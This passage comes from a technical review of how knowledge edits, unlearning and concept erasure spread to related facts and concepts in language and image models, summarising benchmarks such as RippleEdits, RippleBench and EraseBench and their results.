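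Even the exact formulas describe only the output of the edited layer, so a share of 0.80 doesn't mean that the model draws donkeys 80% worse. A large shift may have no effect on the later layers, or a small one may be enough to change the answer. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, studied language models whose knowledge they controlled, and found that a fact's vulnerability to other edits is closely related to how densely the vectors for possible answers are packed. We would expect this if a small shift can change the answer when the vectors for two answers are close together.

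## What spreads when a language model is edited or made to forget

The calculations above treat a fact edit as a change to the value stored at one subject's key. If that is roughly right, an edit should easily disturb other facts about the same subject. It should also often fail to update facts that follow logically from the edited one, because the calculation ignores logical relations between facts. Researchers have tested both predictions by asking edited models questions. For unlearning, they have measured how far the loss of knowledge extends beyond the target.

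### Six tests of an edited fact

Cohen and colleagues introduced the term "ripple effect" for edited models and made the first broad measurement of it. They built a benchmark called RippleEdits from Wikidata, a public database of facts. It contains 4,000 edits, although the paper's abstract gives 5,000. Of these, 2,000 add facts that had recently entered Wikidata, 1,000 concern randomly chosen subjects, and 1,000 concern popular subjects, whose Wikipedia pages were among the most viewed. The edits in the random and popular groups insert false facts, such as that the capital of France is London.

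Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 follow-up questions, roughly 98,000 in total. To generate them, Cohen and colleagues wrote logical rules and sentence templates for 54 relations. The rules don't always determine which facts an edit should change. Under one rule, siblings have the same mother, so giving Prince a new sibling could change who his mother is, but the paper also uses his mother as an example of a fact that the edit should not change.

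To keep other kinds of failure out of the scores, Cohen and colleagues count an edit only if the model gives the new answer when asked directly, and a follow-up question only if the model already knew the other facts needed to answer it. For instance, if an edit changes someone's mother, they check that the model can name the new mother's children before asking it about the person's new siblings.

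The table gives an example of each test and two sets of scores, in percent, averaged over the three groups of edits. For the first set, MEMIT edited the weights of GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters). For the second, Cohen and colleagues put the new fact in the prompt of the much larger GPT-3 without changing its weights.

| Test | What should hold after Prince gains a sibling, Nicholas Carminowe | GPT-2, edited with MEMIT | GPT-3, new fact in the prompt |
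|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Prince is Carminowe's sibling | 29 | 44 |
| Compositionality I | the professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | 35 | 90 |
| Compositionality II | the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe | 39 | 82 |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling | 98 | 100 |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | 73 | 100 |
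| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before | 39 | 86 |

Across all the models whose weights were edited, the average over the six tests was between 38 and 66. These averages overstate how well the edits worked. When MEMIT edited facts about popular subjects in GPT-2, it averaged 49.6, but two of the six scores were 100 and the other four averaged only 24. One of the two perfect scores was for preservation, the least reliable of the six tests because it has only about one question for every two edits.

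The low score for relation specificity is the clearest sign of collateral damage. The filters kept only questions the model could answer before the edit, yet afterwards it got about 60% of them wrong. The figure was similar for ROME and slightly worse for MEND, which trains a second network to turn the gradient for a new fact into a change of weights. One would expect these errors if the facts about a subject share a key and the edit replaces the value stored there.

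The results of the two compositionality tests fit the key explanation less well. In the first test, a question about the profession of Prince's siblings contains his name, so the model computes his key and retrieves the edited value. In the second, a question about the founder of Paisley Park Records should be harder, because the model must first work out who the founder is, and by then the computation may already have passed the edited layers. The second test was harder for popular subjects, where MEMIT scored 45 on the first test and 21 on the second. For recently added facts, however, it scored 30 on the first and 46 on the second. The two tests ask about different facts, which may account for part of the difference in both cases.

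An edit's severity, the number of other facts that have to change because of it, also affects how well it spreads. When editing GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, ROME scored 53.8 on logical generalisation for random subjects and 5.5 for popular ones. The edits in both groups are false facts made in the same way, but a popular subject appears in about nine times as many Wikidata triples. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects are harder because more facts follow from each edit. But having more facts to update doesn't explain why the model fails on a larger fraction of the questions. Perhaps the consequences of a well-known fact appear so often in the training text that the model stores them separately instead of deriving them. Editing the original fact would then leave those copies in place.

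### Wrong answers are rarely the old answers

When an edited model gets a related fact wrong, the edit has often changed its answer rather than left the old one in place. Cohen and colleagues sampled 200 such failures for each of three models and two methods and sorted them by hand. After a ROME edit, the model gave its old answer in only 20 to 27% of the failures. In another 31 to 45% it avoided the question, for example by writing that the answer was "unknown" or "a mystery". In the rest it named something incorrect or produced unrelated text.

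The edit therefore usually affected the related fact without producing the right new answer. Overlap between keys can spread a change to a neighbouring fact, but it can't make that change correct.

Supplying the new fact in the prompt works much better than editing the weights, at least in the more capable models. The prompt consists of "Imagine that" followed by the new fact and then the question. On random subjects, the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA averaged 48.7 when ROME edited its weights and 82.5 when Cohen and colleagues put the fact in the prompt. So LLaMA could infer many of the consequences when the new fact was in its prompt. The problem is more in how the edit stores the fact than in any general inability to reason about it.

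When prompting failed, LLaMA usually avoided the question (71% of failures) instead of answering wrongly. GPT-3 did this even more often on the logical questions, which helps explain its low score of 44 there. LLaMA scored higher on those questions despite being 25 times smaller.

### Newer editors and newer models

Methods published since then almost always succeed at the direct edit but have made little progress on its consequences. *MetaKE* (2026) introduces an editor that simulates the weight update while searching for the new value, so that it can allow for the part of the change the update won't make. After 2,000 of its edits, Llama 3 gave the new answer to 97% of the direct questions. On the popular edits in RippleEdits, applied one at a time, MetaKE scored 10% on compositionality II, compared with 6% for AlphaEdit, an earlier method that uses null-space constraints to protect existing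 knowledge.

Even the direct edit is not always reliable. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* tests MEMIT on 100 of the popular edits. In Qwen2.5, 99% of the edits succeeded, but only 44% did in Llama 3. Among the successful edits, Qwen2.5 scored 6% on logical generalisation, 39% on compositionality I and 41% on relation specificity, while Llama 3 scored 19%, 45% and 65%. Llama 3's scores cover fewer than half of the edits, and probably the easier ones, so they don't show that it handles consequences better.

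Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, compared several methods on the same 100 RippleEdits subjects. Two of them keep the edits apart from the original weights. WISE puts them in a side memory, and Singh's own method, INLAY, keeps them in an external table and raises the score of the stored answer when a question matches. The scores are percentages over all the tests:

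| Method | GPT-J | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| new fact retrieved and placed in the prompt | 40 | 44 |
| WISE | 34 | 14 |
| INLAY | 23 | 29 |
| AlphaEdit | 14 | 17 |
| ROME | 13 | 15 |
| no edit | 7 | 15 |

The last two rows for Qwen2.5 are nearly equal, although Singh confirmed that the ROME edits had taken effect. An unedited model can pass the tests for facts that should stay the same, so the edits presumably gained about as many points for propagation as they lost for collateral damage. WISE is harder to compare with the other methods because its edits accumulated, while the others started afresh each time.

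The scores are lower than those of Cohen and colleagues, probably because Singh did not remove the questions that the model couldn't answer to begin with. The choice of scoring and prompts can also reverse a ranking. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *RIPPLECOT*, also tested GPT-J on RippleEdits, but ROME scored 48 and the "Imagine that" prompt 26. For Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on LLaMA, they found that prompting did better, as the others had, with a score of 82 against ROME's 69.

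One example from *MetaKE* shows several ways an edit can go wrong. The edit makes Tapio Kantanen, a Finnish runner, a citizen of Bulgaria, and the edited model must then continue a sentence about his passport. GPT-2 edited with AlphaEdit produced text that gave him a Romanian passport and then placed his home in Bulgaria. Llama 3 edited with MEMIT repeated the word "French" many times, then the word "English". Llama 3 edited with MetaKE gave him a Bulgarian passport, but also a Bulgarian birthplace and Bulgarian parents. The paper counts this as a coherent success. But a change of citizenship doesn't change where a person was born, so the new birthplace would be collateral damage if Llama 3 could give the correct one before the edit.

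Knowledge far from the edited facts usually survives. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, MEMIT was used to make 2,000 edits at once to LLaDA, a model that fills in masked words. LLaDA's average on six general language tests was 76.3 before the edits and 76.8 after. Yet after single edits, the same model got about a third of the relation-specificity answers wrong, which general ability tests alone would not have shown.

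Long series of edits are riskier. In Singh's tests, after 25 consecutive ROME edits, GPT-2 had lost both the earlier edits and the unrelated facts he was tracking. MEMIT caused no such loss in the same kind of test on GPT-J. However, *MetaKE* reports that MEMIT deteriorated more than the newer methods over a series of up to 5,000 edits to GPT-2.

### Questions that need several facts

A second benchmark, MQuAKE (Zhong and colleagues, 2023), consists of questions that require chaining two, three or four facts. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an edit that says Richard Dawkins wrote *Misery*. If the edited model is asked for the citizenship of the person who wrote *Misery*, it should give Dawkins's instead of Stephen King's. The compositionality tests require the same kind of step, but MQuAKE's chains can be longer.

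On the version with false edits, GPT-J answered 18% of the questions correctly after ROME and 12% after MEMIT, while Vicuna-7B answered 12% and 9%, respectively. The scoring was generous, since the model needed to answer only one of three wordings of each question correctly. Accuracy fell further when MEMIT made many edits at once, to under 2% with 3,000 edits in GPT-J.

Zhao and colleagues got far better results by putting the new fact in the prompt with five worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. GPT-J then reached 82% and Vicuna 87%. Most of Vicuna's gain came from the examples, since it reached only 21% with the new fact alone. Once a model has written that Dawkins wrote *Misery*, it only has to recall one more fact, his citizenship.

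Singh found something similar with INLAY. Most of the chains in MQuAKE contain one edited fact, and the model has to supply the others from memory. His first program looked up every step among the stored edits and stopped when it found no match, so it answered only 5% of the questions. When he let the model answer the unmatched steps itself, accuracy rose to 47.5%, compared with 22.5% when he asked it the whole question at once. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in combining an edited fact with old ones in a single pass through the network.

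MQuAKE covers only part of what RippleEdits does. *ChainEdit* (2025), which proposes an editor guided by logical rules, leaves MQuAKE out because it mainly tests how well a model strings simple facts together. Low scores on MQuAKE are good evidence that edits fail to propagate, but the benchmark can't detect an edit that spreads too far, because the correct answer to every question is the edited answer or something that follows from it. An editor that applied its new fact to everything would lose no points. Singh tried each possible response of his system on 1,689 questions from MQuAKE and two similar benchmarks, and ignoring the edit was never the only response that worked.

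### Unlearning a whole subject

Unlearning adds no new fact to propagate, so any loss of harmless knowledge around the target is damage. To measure how far this damage extends, Rinberg and colleagues started from the 1,273 biology questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy and had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, assign a topic to each, which gave 584 seed topics. For every topic, a search program found the 1,000 most similar articles in the English Wikipedia. Claude then extracted facts from the articles and turned them into four-option multiple-choice questions.

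The resulting dataset, RippleBench-WMDP-Bio, has 352,961 questions. Unlike RippleEdits, it was built without handwritten rules, so other researchers can run the same program on a different subject.

Rinberg and colleagues mainly measure the similarity of two articles by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, or embeddings. They also use a simpler measure, ranking articles by how close they are to the topic, with the nearest at rank 1. For the topic "influenza B virus", the first ten articles include those on influenza and influenza A virus. Ranks 50 to 100 include rhinovirus, which causes colds, and ranks 250 to 500 include herd immunity and DNA sequencing. Beyond about rank 500, the articles are unrelated to the topic, such as one about a cyberattack on the British Library.

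Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct, using edited models that other researchers had already published. The original model was about equally accurate at every distance. All eight edited models lost the most accuracy close to the target, and nearly all of them improved with distance. The methods differed in how much they lost and how quickly the loss faded:

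| Method | How it makes the model forget | Close to the target | Farther away |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | raises the loss on dangerous texts and lowers it on harmless ones | accuracy down by more than 25% | large losses at every distance |
| TAR | trains the model to resist later attempts to restore the knowledge | accuracy down by more than 25% | large losses at every distance |
| ELM | imitates a novice's text | clear drop | smooth recovery |
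| RMU with adversarial training | scrambles activations while an opponent disturbs them | moderate drop | less damage than GradDiff or TAR |
| RR | sends dangerous texts' activations in unrelated directions | moderate drop | close to the original |
| PB&J | removes chosen directions from the activations | moderate drop | close to the original |

Some damage was still visible beyond rank 50, where articles like the one on rhinovirus appear. Earlier evaluations of the same methods found minimal losses because they used a general exam, and most of its questions have little to do with biology.

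Methods that caused more forgetting near the target generally also did more damage at ranks 50 and 500. This is only weak evidence that related topics share representations. In the single-matrix calculation, doubling the requested change doubles the shift at every other key, so a stronger edit would do more damage everywhere whatever the pattern of overlap. The decline in damage with distance is more informative, because a method that merely made the model worse at answering questions would lower its accuracy equally at every rank.

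Rinberg and colleagues count many articles more than once, which probably makes that decline look more gradual than it is. The edited models had to forget all of the dangerous biology at once, and an article that ranks 400th for anthrax may rank third for influenza. The benchmark counts such an article at both distances. On average, each question appears almost eight times. Some of the damage measured at distant ranks may therefore come from articles close to a different target. Assigning each article only to its nearest seed topic would remove this effect. Rinberg and colleagues considered doing so but chose the simpler method.

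### How the damage develops during training

The published models include eight checkpoints for each method, saved at successive stages of unlearning. With RMU, accuracy on concepts near the target fell steadily. With ELM, it dropped sharply at first and then partly recovered. With GradDiff, it also fell and later partly recovered.

ELM's retain loss could explain its partial recovery, because the loss begins to act only after some harmless knowledge is lost. But RMU also has a retain term and showed no recovery. ELM's retain loss compares the model's final predictions with the original ones, while RMU's compares activations at a single layer. Rinberg and colleagues don't test whether this difference matters, and the two methods differ in other ways too.

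The damage a method appears to do depends on when training stops. An early ELM checkpoint would seem to damage neighbouring topics more than a later one. But some of the knowledge near the target that returns with further training may be what the developer wanted to remove.

### The same curves in other models

Rinberg and colleagues repeated the measurement for ELM on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and a compressed version of Yi-34B. When they plotted the loss of accuracy against distance, the curves for the four models were nearly identical. They conclude that the shape of the ripple depends on the unlearning method, not the model.

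The evidence for this is strongest for ELM, the only method tested on all four model families. These families are not fully independent, because Zephyr is a fine-tuned version of Mistral.

The models' internal structure could also explain the identical curves. Llama, Mistral and Yi were all trained on large collections of web text, in which anthrax appears near other bacteria and seldom near the British Library. Their representations of topics may therefore overlap in similar ways, in which case the effects of the same method would spread similarly in each model. Separating the two explanations would require models that represent these topics differently, for instance because they were trained on different texts. The agreement between model families does make it unlikely that the curve for Llama 3 was an accident of one training run.

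### How far to trust the curves

More than 60 crowd workers checked the stages of the benchmark by choosing which of two Wikipedia subjects was more closely related to a topic. When one subject was among the ten nearest and the other was distant, they agreed with the program's ranking 85 to 97% of the time. When both were distant, agreement fell to about 50%. The ranking is therefore meaningful for broad bands of distance but not for small differences in rank.

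The workers also answered some of the easier questions. They got 76% right with the extracted facts in front of them and 48% without, which confirms that the facts usually contain the answer. Accuracy did not change much with distance, so the curves are unlikely to come from worse questions at some ranks.

Multiple choice is a crude measure of knowledge, because a model may recognise the right option without being able to explain the subject, or fail the format although it still knows the facts. The correct answers are also unevenly distributed, with C correct for 44% of the questions and A for only 10%. This skews comparisons between the original and edited models if unlearning changes how the model guesses. An edited model that knew nothing would score 44% if it always chose C, but 10% if it always chose A. Rinberg and colleagues argue that the uneven distribution doesn't affect comparisons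 because both models face the same questions, but this assumes that both guess in the same way.

The models have between 7 and 34 billion parameters. Cohen and colleagues found that ROME handled the consequences of fact edits better in larger models, across a range from 345 million to 20 billion parameters. ELM shows no sign of such a trend, since its results on Yi-34B are similar to those on the smaller models, but leading models are now far larger than any of these.

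### The gap between the test questions and their neighbours

Rinberg and colleagues' other main finding was that the edited models did poorly on the original questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy but much better on RippleBench questions about the closest Wikipedia articles, which often cover the same microbes and toxins. This gap appeared with most of the methods. It looked smaller on the cosine scale than on the rank scale, because the first few ranks can be very close together in cosine similarity.

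Rinberg and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the forgetting is shallow. They think the methods suppress particular ways of phrasing a question and leave most of the underlying concept intact. An evaluator who used only the original test would then conclude that the model had forgotten a subject when it had only stopped answering certain questions about it. RMU and ELM train on dangerous texts full of specialist language, so a question in similar language may trigger the learned response more reliably than a plain question drawn from an encyclopedia.

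Part of the gap could have a less worrying cause. The original questions concern knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, whereas a Wikipedia article about anthrax also covers its history, its symptoms and its effects on cattle. An ideal method would remove the weapon-related knowledge and keep the rest, so it would also show a large gap. The finding establishes that the models kept many facts about the dangerous topics, but these may not include the facts that would help someone build a weapon.

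Ambiguous words may also widen the gap, since a few of the nearest articles are about a different meaning of the same term. A more direct test would be to reword the original questions without changing the facts they test, and compare the edited model's accuracy on both versions. If accuracy rose with the new wording, the knowledge would still be in the model. If it stayed low, the methods would have removed specific facts and left related ones in place, which is closer to what their designers intended.

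## What spreads when a concept is erased from an image model

If an erasure changes other concepts according to how much their keys overlap with the target's, it should damage close neighbours most. It should also affect neighbours and subtypes of the target alike, because the overlap doesn't indicate whether one concept is a type of another. Researchers have tested both predictions on Stable Diffusion by erasing a concept and counting how often the edited model still generates other concepts.

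### A map of damage between 25 concepts

In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) built a test set called NetFive from 25 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They sorted the categories into five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. Each group has an anchor, such as the English springer spaniel, and four relatives. To find the relatives, they generated 500 images of each anchor with the unedited model and ran them through an image classifier. The Clumber spaniel was among the classifier's ten top-ranked labels for 315 of the springer images, and the border collie for 39. "Related" here means that the classifier tended to confuse the two categories before any edit.

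They then erased one concept at a time, training the model to respond to its name as it would to an empty prompt, and drew 500 pictures of each of the 25 concepts. Let $G_0(c)$ be the share of the original model's pictures of $c$ for which the classifier has $c$ among its top five guesses, and $G_e(c)$ the same share after erasing $e$. The impact of $e$ on $c$ is

$$\Delta(e, c) = G_0(c) - G_e(c)$$

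Calculating this for every pair gives a graph with an arrow from each erased concept to each of the others, weighted by the damage.

Erasing a concept mostly damages related concepts. Erasing the English springer reduced its score to zero and sharply lowered the scores of the other dogs, while the scores of most vehicles, instruments and buildings stayed about the same. Erasing Taylor Swift, Van Gogh, guns or nudity, none of which has a related concept in the set, had little effect on the other concepts.

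The graph is also asymmetric, since erasing one concept can harm a second more than erasing the second harms the first. A symmetric measure of similarity, such as the angle between two vectors, cannot explain this on its own, but shared representations can. Under the ROME formula, an edit aimed at $a$ gives $b$ the share $a^{T}C^{-1}b\,/\,a^{T}C^{-1}a$. An edit aimed at $b$ gives $a$ the same numerator divided by $b^{T}C^{-1}b$, so the two shares usually differ. Bui and colleagues trained their models by gradient descent, so the formula only illustrates how an asymmetry could arise.

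Pictures of oboes and bell cotes (small shelters for bells on a roof) got worse whichever concept Bui and colleagues erased. The original model drew these two recognisably only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for most of the others. When the researchers repeated the experiment on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the fragile concepts were the bell cote and the projector, which that model drew poorly. Pictures of a weakly learned concept are probably barely recognisable to the classifier already, so even a small change makes many of them unrecognisable.

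Controls should match the neighbours in how well the original model draws them. An experimenter who used the oboe, which the original model draws poorly, as a control would conclude that erasing a dog damages everything. Dividing by the original accuracy, as the neighbour preservation score does, wouldn't fix this, because concepts the model draws poorly lose a larger fraction of their original accuracy.

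The measured damage also depends on how strict the test is. Counting the classifier's top five guesses allows for confusion between similar breeds but hides small losses. With stricter measures, the largest losses were still in concepts near the target, but weaker ones appeared in more distant concepts. Bui and colleagues therefore say only that the damage doesn't spread *strongly*. The damage stayed local when they replaced the target with another concept instead of an empty prompt, although the choice of replacement changed its size.

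### Objects, artists and paired words

NetFive covers only visual similarity. EraseBench, a benchmark by Amara and colleagues, covers four kinds of relation: objects that look alike (cat and tiger), artists with similar styles (Van Gogh and Cézanne), words that go together (lock and key), and subset–superset. Despite its name, the subset–superset group mostly pairs members of the same category, such as goldfish and guppy.

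They erased 8 to 15 targets of each kind from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with five methods. Besides ESD and UCE, they used MACE, which trains a separate adapter for each concept and merges the adapters with a formula; Receler, which inserts small "eraser" layers after the cross-attention layers; and AdvUnlearn, which trains the model against prompts designed to bring the target back. For every concept, they generated ten pictures from each of more than ten prompts and used CLIP to check whether the concept appeared. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which it did. The first two columns are for the object targets and should be low, and the other three should stay close to the unedited model's values.

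| Method | Target | Paraphrases of target | Similar objects | Similar artists | Paired words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unedited | 87 | 90 | 85 | 69 | 89 |
| UCE | 42 | 68 | 83 | 61 | 86 |
| MACE | 16 | 38 | 66 | 49 | 71 |
| ESD | 25 | 51 | 66 | 40 | 71 |
| AdvUnlearn | 9 | 39 | 64 | 27 | 65 |
| Receler | 8 | 20 | 65 | 23 | 58 |

UCE does the least damage to similar objects, but it also leaves the target in 42% of the pictures. The other four methods damage similar objects about equally, even though ESD leaves the target in three times as many pictures as Receler. A method can therefore erase the target less often without doing less damage to similar objects.

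Erasure spreads most between artists' styles. After Receler erased an artist, only 23% of the pictures in a similar artist's style were recognisable, down from 69% in the original model. Erasing Degas changed pictures in the style of Mary Cassatt, and erasing Kandinsky removed the geometric shapes from pictures in the style of Malevich. Styles may share more features than objects do. Another possible explanation is that the original model was weaker on these styles to begin with, since the oboe and bell cote suggest that weaker concepts are more fragile in any case. Comparing artists and objects that the original model draws equally well would separate the two explanations.

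In the subset–superset group, the score for related concepts fell from 92% to 67% with MACE, 60% with AdvUnlearn and 37% with Receler. After Receler erased "goldfish", the model drew a recognisable clownfish 19% of the time, down from 100%.

The paired words show that erasing a concept can also damage concepts that look different from it. Erasing "lock" reduced the share of recognisable keys from 98% to 72% with AdvUnlearn, 50% with MACE and 30% with Receler. Keys and locks often appear together in captions and photographs, so the model may represent them in overlapping ways. The effect varies from pair to pair. Erasing "cup" lowered the score for saucers only from 87% to between 68% and 80%.

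When Amara and colleagues erased cats, goats or seals, the unrelated objects they tested, houses and hot-air balloons, stayed recognisable in every picture with all five methods. This agrees with the impact graph, but the test is unlikely to reveal slight damage because the model always draws these two objects correctly.

The individual results for "cat" also show that an edit can miss part of a concept while suppressing related ones. AdvUnlearn reduced cats to 19% of pictures but left kittens at 87%, and it also reduced lynxes from 94% to 74%. Receler removed nearly all the kittens but also reduced tigers from 100% to 27%.

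### Explicit content and picture quality

For explicit and sensitive content, Amara and colleagues report a single score for each of three methods. The score is the harmonic mean of the percentages of targets removed, paraphrases removed and similar concepts kept, so one low percentage lowers it sharply.

| Method | Similar objects | Subset–superset | Paired words |
|---|---|---|---|
| unedited | 16 | 23 | 20 |
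| UCE | 63 | 63 | 76 |
| AdvUnlearn | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| Receler | 68 | 56 | 75 |

For ordinary concepts, the same three methods scored between 49 and 78, so explicit content doesn't seem to be consistently harder. The combined score doesn't distinguish between failing to erase the target and damaging its neighbours. The category is also broad, since it includes miniskirts, kimonos and tattoos as well as nudity, guns and blood. Some of the pairs are sensible tests, such as whether a model with nudity erased can still draw the Venus de Milo. Others are doubtful, such as whether a model with guns erased can still draw a "weapon", since a gun is one kind of weapon.

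Recognition rates also don't measure image quality, since a cheetah with a misplaced leg is still recognisable as a cheetah. Erasing "cat" lowered an automatic score for freedom from visible flaws, produced by a model trained on human ratings, from 88 to between 72 and 75 across the three methods tested. UCE scored lowest, although it was the best at keeping similar objects recognisable. Eleven people who compared pictures from before and after UCE edits also preferred the originals for overall quality and for having fewer distortions.

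### Erasures that miss the target's own kinds

Saha and colleagues tested both failures with more elaborate prompts. Their benchmark, Side Effect Evaluation (SEE), uses 79 everyday objects in 11 superclasses, such as vehicle, animal and food. Each prompt names an object and can add a size, a colour and a material, from "car" to "small red wooden car". Each attribute has three possible values or can be omitted, which gives $4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$ prompts per object and 5,056 altogether. They generated four images per prompt and checked them using CLIP and three models that answer questions about images.

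They compared six methods. Two are new here: RECE, which repeats UCE's calculation on vectors that still bring the target back, and SPM, which attaches very small adapters to the model. The table scores them by the tree rule described earlier, with CLIP as the judge. The figures are percentages:

| Method | Target and everything beneath it | All other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| unedited | 93 | 92 |
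| UCE | 30 | 67 |
| RECE | 23 | 58 |
| MACE | 29 | 55 |
| AdvUnlearn | 25 | 55 |
| ESD | 33 | 54 |
| SPM | 34 | 53 |

Every method leaves some of the target concept in place and damages other concepts. An edited model still draws roughly a quarter to a third of what should have been erased, and its accuracy on everything else falls by more than a quarter. In one example, erasing "cup" with four of the methods reduced accuracy on cups from 92% to 8–10%, but also reduced accuracy on wine glasses from 91% to 41–47%.

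Saha and colleagues also plotted accuracy against distance from the target, measured by the similarity of CLIP's text vectors or by the number of attributes that differ. Accuracy was lowest near the target and rose with distance, both for prompts that fell under the target and for those that did not. Models could still draw red birds after "bird" was erased, and every method that erased "blue couch" also stopped the model from drawing a blue chair.

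This pattern fits the key calculation. An edit acts on whatever lies close to the target's name, but a concept doesn't end at a fixed distance from its name. A small red wooden car is still a car, even though the prompt describes much else. A bus resembles a car but isn't one. A stronger edit would remove more of the red birds and probably damage more neighbouring concepts. However, RECE removed more of the target than SPM and also preserved more of the other concepts.

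Erasing a superclass mostly failed to remove the objects in it. After "vehicle" was erased, prompts for cars, bicycles and other vehicles still produced vehicles in 92 to 95% of pictures, compared with 96% before. For seven of the 11 superclasses, more than 80% of pictures still showed the erased class, whichever method was used. (The paper gives six in its introduction and eight in its results.) The lowest rates, around 60%, were for "kitchen" and "indoor", which are odd names for a class of objects, since few people would erase "indoor" to remove scissors and teddy bears.

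Indirect descriptions can bring back an erased concept in a similar way. In *Erasing with Precision*, Fuchi and Takagi (2025) tested 11 erasure methods on 18 concepts. In one example, SPM had erased Van Gogh's style from a model, but the prompt "A painting of starry night" brought it back without mentioning him. They also tested whether an edited model still follows the rest of a prompt that names the erased concept. If Elon Musk has been erased, for instance, a prompt for a photo of him should produce a photo of somebody else. Many methods did poorly on both tests, but almost all preserved unrelated concepts well.

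### How local is the damage?

That last result is hard to reconcile with SEE, where the average for "all other concepts" fell by at least 25 percentage points. Most of those concepts are unrelated to the target. When the target is a car, for example, they include forks and handbags. Bui and colleagues and Amara and colleagues found almost no harm to unrelated objects.

The prompts may explain part of the difference. In SEE, 54 of every 64 prompts specify at least two attributes, so the model has more to get wrong than when it draws "a house". An edit that slightly weakened the model's ability to follow prompts would affect these prompts first. But the unedited model scored 92% on them, so it was not already weak on them in the way it was on the oboe.

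SEE gives some support to the idea that concepts a model draws poorly are more easily lost. The three objects that the methods erased most easily were the fork, the bed and the toaster, which the unedited model drew recognisably only 37 to 38% of the time. The three hardest to erase were the car, the couch and the teddy bear, which it drew recognisably 95 to 97% of the time. SPM left cars in 81% of the pictures it should have removed them from.

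The studies all find that erasing a concept does the most damage to closely related concepts, but they differ on how much a single erasure harms more distant ones. Testing the same edited models on both simple and elaborate prompts would help settle this.

### Attributes that move to another object

Some of the damage depends little on how similar the concepts are. Saha and colleagues erased an object from the models, then prompted them for that object alongside another, such as a wooden bench and a bird. The unedited model wrongly gave the first object's attribute to the second in 35% of pictures. After erasure, the rate ranged from 52% with the UCE method to 61% with SPM. When the bench disappeared, the model often drew a wooden bird.

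Maps of the model's attention showed the influence of the word "wooden" moving from the bench to the bird. After the bench is erased, "wooden" remains in the prompt, and the model applies it to whatever is left. A bird does not particularly resemble a bench, so overlap between the two concepts is an unlikely cause, and any other object in the prompt might have been affected in the same way.

Size leaked most often after an erasure, in 67 to 76% of pictures. But it had already leaked in 55% before the erasure, perhaps because it is hard to say what counts as a large donut. Colour leakage rose the most, from 20% to 46–50%.

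### Damage from many erasures

A company that removes concepts on request will have to edit the same model repeatedly. Saha and colleagues found that removing all the variants of "couch" one after another erased the couch more reliably than removing them together. But they scored only the target concept, so removing the variants one after another may also have done more damage to other concepts.

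Erasing even a few concepts at once can damage many others. Bui and colleagues erased five unrelated objects together and tested five others. The unedited model drew those others recognisably 98% of the time, compared with 73% after erasure with MACE, 56% with ESD and 50% with UCE. They also erased all 25 NetFive concepts together. UCE left almost nothing recognisable. With ESD, average recognition fell from 98% to 61% for 25 similar concepts and from 96% to 78% for 50 unrelated ones. Similar concepts were still damaged most, but the damage was no longer confined to them.

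In *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, George, Murata and colleagues (2025) measured how the pattern changes with each removal request. They removed ten concepts one after another from Stable Diffusion 1.5, including Pikachu, Brad Pitt, apples and Van Gogh's style, and averaged the results over five random orders. They used a visual question-answering model to check the pictures. The table gives the percentage of correct pictures for related concepts, then for unrelated ones. Concept Ablation trains the image model to produce a replacement concept when prompted for the target, and gradient projection is a method designed for successive requests.

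| Method | After 1 erasure | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 55 / 77 | 29 / 28 | 9 / 8 |
| MACE | 69 / 83 | 6 / 3 | 3 / 2 |
| UCE | 65 / 39 | 30 / 26 | 8 / 5 |
| Concept Ablation | 73 / 84 | 58 / 64 | 34 / 34 |
| gradient projection | 68 / 85 | 69 / 78 | 61 / 71 |

After one erasure, every method except UCE damaged related concepts more than unrelated ones. After ten, the difference had disappeared for the first four methods because the whole model had deteriorated. Ten targets have more related concepts than one, but that can't explain why MACE fell to 3% on unrelated concepts after only five erasures. Gradient projection avoided this deterioration, but its success at erasing the targets fell from 99% to 83%.

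*Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* extends the series to 100 erasures and tests 100 other concepts of the same type. Its methods include SPEED, which uses a null-space constraint to protect a fixed list of concepts, and CEASE, which the paper introduces and which adds two constraints against interference between edits. The figures are the percentages of pictures in which an automatic judge recognised the person or object.

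| Method | Erased celebrities | Other celebrities | Erased objects | Other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unedited | 88 | 71 | 80 | 79 |
| ESD | 23 | 13 | 29 | 28 |
| Concept Ablation | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| UCE | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| SPEED | 0 | 54 | 6 | 66 |
| CEASE | 4 | 66 | 12 | 71 |

By this stage, the objects ESD was supposed to erase were as recognisable as the ones it was supposed to keep, and the celebrities it was supposed to erase were more recognisable than the others.

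SPEED kept most of the other celebrities but damaged everyday scenes, lowering the CLIP score on ordinary captions from 26.5 to 22.1. Concept Ablation lost all the other celebrities but damaged everyday scenes less, with a score of 24.3. SPEED's list presumably protected celebrities better than everyday scenes.

### Why the damage accumulates

The calculation for a single matrix explains how small changes can add up. Let edit $i$ change the target's value by the vector $a_i$, and let $u_i^{T}k$ be the share of that change which another key $k$ receives. After $N$ edits, the squared length of the total change at $k$ is

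$$\Big\lVert \sum_{i} (u_i^{T}k)\,a_i \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_{i} (u_i^{T}k)^2\lVert a_i\rVert^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} (u_i^{T}k)(u_j^{T}k)\,a_i^{T}a_j$$

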